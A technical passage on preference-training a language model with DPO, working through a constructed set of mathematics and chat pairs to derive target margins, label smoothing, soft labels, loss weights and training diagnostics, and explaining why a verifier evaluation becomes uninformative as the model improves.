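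In a mixed set, MixDPO's rule could wrongly assign correct-or-incorrect pairs to fine-tuning, because averaged ratings can leave them with a small label gap. Fine-tuning would make the right answer more likely without making the wrong one less likely. The developer should check whether the answers differ in correctness before looking at the gap.

### A constructed training set

This example uses an invented training set of 6,000 mathematics pairs and 4,000 chat pairs. The model to be trained wrote all the solutions, and about half its attempts succeed. The verifier misjudges 3% of single answers in either direction. A judge rated the chat answers, and there are 1,000 pairs at each label gap from 1 to 4. Both answers in every chat pair passed a fact check.

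For the mathematics pairs, these error rates give a probability of 0.97 that the chosen answer is the better one, so the target margin is 3.48. Both would be lower on problems that the model rarely solves. The DPO loss with label smoothing of 0.03 is lowest at a margin of 3.48.

A likelihood term on the chosen solution guards against displacement, but it can push the margin past its target. With β = 0.1, smoothing pulls an overly large margin back with a strength of at most 0.003 on each answer. A likelihood term with α = 1, the value Pang, Yuan and colleagues tested, pushes up the log-probability of a 200-token solution with a strength of 0.005. If the two log-probabilities could move independently, the margin would settle at 5.3 with α = 1 and at 3.7 with α = 0.2. The example starts with α = 0.2 because 3.7 is close to the intended value.

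For chat pairs, soft labels give each label gap its own finite target. Suppose a second judge agrees with 65% of the labels at a gap of 1, so the log-odds are about 0.6. If the log-odds grow in proportion to the gap, the soft label for a gap g is σ(0.6 × g). They may not, so the team should check agreement at other gaps too.

| Group | Probability used as target | Target margin | Initial push ÷ β |
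|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, gap 1 | 0.65 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| Chat, gap 2 | 0.77 | 1.2 | 0.27 |
| Chat, gap 3 | 0.86 | 1.8 | 0.36 |
| Chat, gap 4 | 0.92 | 2.4 | 0.42 |
| Mathematics | 0.97 | 3.5 | 0.47 |

At the first step, the mathematics pairs contribute 6,000 × 0.47 = 2,820 units of push and the chat pairs contribute 4,000 × 0.30, or about 1,200. Mathematics therefore supplies 70% of the total with 60% of the pairs. Weighting the chat loss by 2.4 makes the two contributions roughly equal without changing either group's target margins.

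Equal pushes can still produce gradients of different sizes, so before training the team should compare the two groups' total gradients on a few hundred pairs. If the weighted chat gradient is 1.5 times as large as the other, the weight should drop to 1.6. Every batch should contain both kinds of pair so that training doesn't end on only one kind.

The balance will shift during training, but that is no reason to keep adjusting the weight. Once all the margins reach 1, the average push is smaller on a chat pair (0.07) than on a mathematics pair (0.24) because the chat pairs are nearer their targets.

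The verifier's errors leave about 175 pairs in which both solutions are correct and another 175 in which both are wrong. Real verifiers reject correct answers far more often than they accept wrong ones, so in practice pairs with two correct solutions would be more common. A second check of the rejected solutions, especially those that write the answer in an unusual form, would find many of these pairs.

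Such a pair should leave the mathematics group. If the judge rates one solution at least a point clearer, the pair can join the graded group with the matching soft label. Otherwise, the team should drop the pair and keep both solutions as texts for the likelihood term. Pang and colleagues ran DPO on 2,000 high-quality chat pairs with identical ratings. The length-controlled win rate fell from 3.7% to 2.7% on Llama and rose from 2.4% to 4.2% on Mistral, so training on a preference between equally rated responses brings no dependable gain. Reversing the pairs, as in SD-DPO, isn't necessary here because one model wrote both solutions, so the chosen and rejected sides don't have distinct styles. It would be worth trying if the chosen solutions came from an answer key.

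The settings rest on different kinds of evidence.

| Setting | Choice | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Order of answers | Correctness first, then quality | Experiment on engine designs; no difference on GSM8K |
| Mathematics loss | DPO with smoothing of 0.03 | Derivation |
| Likelihood term, mathematics | α = 0.2 | Experiments for the term at α = 1; derivation for the smaller value |
| Chat loss | DPO with soft labels | Derivation; experiments disagree |
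| Likelihood term, chat | None | Experiments |
| Weights | 1 for mathematics, 2.4 for chat, then corrected | Derivation |
| Two right answers | Graded pair if the gap is at least 1, otherwise no pair | Mostly derivation |

None of the experiments combines these settings, so the team also needs a plain DPO run on the same 10,000 pairs, with its own search over learning rates.

### What to watch during training

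The team should measure the two groups separately, because an average over all the pairs can hide a decline in one group. The thresholds in the table are starting points for this example.

| Quantity | Reading | Change | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate on newly sampled solutions | Falls along with the chosen log-probability | Raise α towards 1, or build new pairs from the current model | Experiments |
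| Margin on mathematics pairs | Above 5 while the pass rate stands still | Stop, or lower the learning rate | Derivation |
| Chat margins at each gap | Much the same at gaps 1 and 4 | Check the ratings; use one soft label for all | Derivation |
| Chat win rate | Below the plain DPO run | Drop the soft labels | Experiments |
| Length of chat answers | Up by more than 10% | Divide log-probabilities by length | Experiments |
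| Size of the two gradients | One twice the other, with both groups far from their targets | Adjust the chat weight | Derivation |
| Verifier error on a checked sample | 6% instead of 3% | Raise smoothing to 0.06, which lowers the target to 2.75 | Derivation |
| Answers that repeat until cut off | More than a few percent | Return to an earlier checkpoint | Experiment |

The last row comes from SD-DPO, in which 2.8% of answers reached the length limit at the best checkpoint and 14% at the end of training.

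A common way of testing the verifier becomes uninformative as the model improves. Suppose the team counts an answer as a success only if it is both correct and clear, and tests the verifier, which checks only correctness, by how often it scores a success above a failure on new outputs. Early on, most failures are wrong answers, which a good verifier separates from the successes. Later, most failures are correct but unclear, and even a perfect verifier gives these the same score as a success, so it does no better on them than a coin toss. Its result is 0.90 if 20% of the failures are correct, and 0.55 if 90% are. In Cieślak and Łubiński's GSM8K runs, the result for a perfect check of the answer format fell from 0.92 to 0.52 for the same reason.

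A team that treated the fall as a fault and retrained the checker on new outputs could make it worse. On the heart-signal task, Cieślak and Łubiński retrained checkers on overall success, and the checkers became worse at recognising infeasible programs in every setting. Retraining on feasibility labels alone did not always prevent this, because the improved models produced so few infeasible programs to learn from. Adding an equal number of programs from before preference training did prevent it. In the constructed example, the team should therefore keep a few hundred wrong solutions from the start of the run and test the verifier on those.
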